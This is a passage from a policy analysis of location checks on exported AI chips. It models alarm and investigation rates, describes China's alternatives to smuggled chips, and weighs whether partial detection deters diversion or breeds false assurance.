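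Honest sites will also cause alarms, for instance when a network fault delays replies. Suppose 2% of honest sites do so in a year. With 40% of sites reporting, there would be 32 true alarms and about 79 false ones, so following up a quarter of the alarms would mean about 28 investigations. If investigators cannot tell true alarms from false ones, about eight of the 28 will involve a real diversion.

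| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Investigations | Diverting sites followed up, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 79 | 28 | 8 |
| Twice as many sites report | 64 | 158 | 28 | 8 |
| Twice as many investigations | 32 | 79 | 56 | 16 |
| Twice as many sites report, and BIS investigates every alarm | 64 | 158 | 222 | 64 |

If BIS can still investigate only 28 alarms, doubling the number of reporting sites would only lengthen the queue of alarms. If smugglers chose chips that don't report, so that only 20% of the diverting sites had reporting chips, investigators would follow up about four diversions instead of eight.

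Even so, the alarms make each investigation far more productive. If BIS visited 28 sites at random, it would find a diversion only about once in four years. Feldgoise's team reached a similar conclusion by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. The simulations depend on the team's assumptions, but their consistency is striking.

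His team also judged that only those two methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to rely on. It found that mail-in inspections are not secure enough, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective.

An 8% chance of follow-up would probably not deter a well-paid smuggler by itself. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, or $37,500 to $50,000 for a $25,000 chip. Even if the smuggler lost the chip at every follow-up, the average loss would be $2,000 per chip. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but mainly for people American prosecutors can reach.

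### What could China use instead?

A forger who can't use a copier may use a printing press, and a child who can't watch a programme on one television may try another. Chinese companies have at least three alternatives to smuggled chips.

Chinese AI firms can buy chips legally. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* predicted that sales under the January 2026 rule would dramatically improve China's capabilities, but few chips had arrived by November. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) think the H200 sales help Chinese AI firms in the short term without changing Beijing's plan to replace American chips.

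They can also use chips made in China. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, say that China's existing machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI chips. Huawei may finish fewer chips than that, and Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, pointed to major remaining bottlenecks. But every chip Huawei does finish reduces the effect of a location check on Nvidia's chips.

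The third alternative is to use American chips outside China, where they would pass a location check. Until the rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent access to these chips legally. They may also have been able to buy them through foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described a gap in the rules of up to 18 months before that, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had existed.

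### Is partial detection worth having?

Supporters of location checks argue that an imperfect check is much better than none. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, argues that each added layer makes evasion harder, more expensive and easier to notice. The worked example supports this argument, because even a noisy alarm is a much better guide to where to visit than random choice.

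On the other hand, officials may rely too heavily on the check, as nuclear inspectors in Iraq once relied on visits to individual facilities. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that people will get around any single point of control and recommends several layers of policy instead.

False assurance would do the most harm if it led BIS to approve more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents larger exports as a benefit of location checks. Suppose the checks cut the share of chips that buyers divert by a third, and BIS responds by allowing twice as many exports. The number of diverted chips would then rise by a third. If BIS didn't change its licensing policy, the same checks would reduce diversion. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how officials would use the information, and testing the technology can't settle that.

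Data could help resolve other parts of the dispute. The most useful evidence would come from inspecting randomly chosen sites, some with location checks and some without, because tips and alarms reveal only diversion that somebody has noticed. If one site in a hundred had diverted its chips, BIS would need about 300 visits for a 95% chance of finding even one. BIS could also publish how many alarms it received, how many were false, how many it investigated and how long the investigations took.

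Chip prices in China would give some indication of whether location checks deter smuggling. Chinese law allows the sale of smuggled chips, so reporters and researchers can observe the market. If the checks made smuggling harder, the premium over the maker's price should rise, although a shortage of legal chips would also raise it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a credible US government estimate of China's total computing power. That estimate would need to include rented capacity to show whether buyers had switched to renting.

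Partial detection would look worthwhile if random inspections found less diversion at reporting sites, and premiums on smuggled chips rose while China's total grew more slowly than expected. If inspections found little diversion at those sites but smuggled chips remained as plentiful and cheap in China as before, the checks would probably be giving false assurance.
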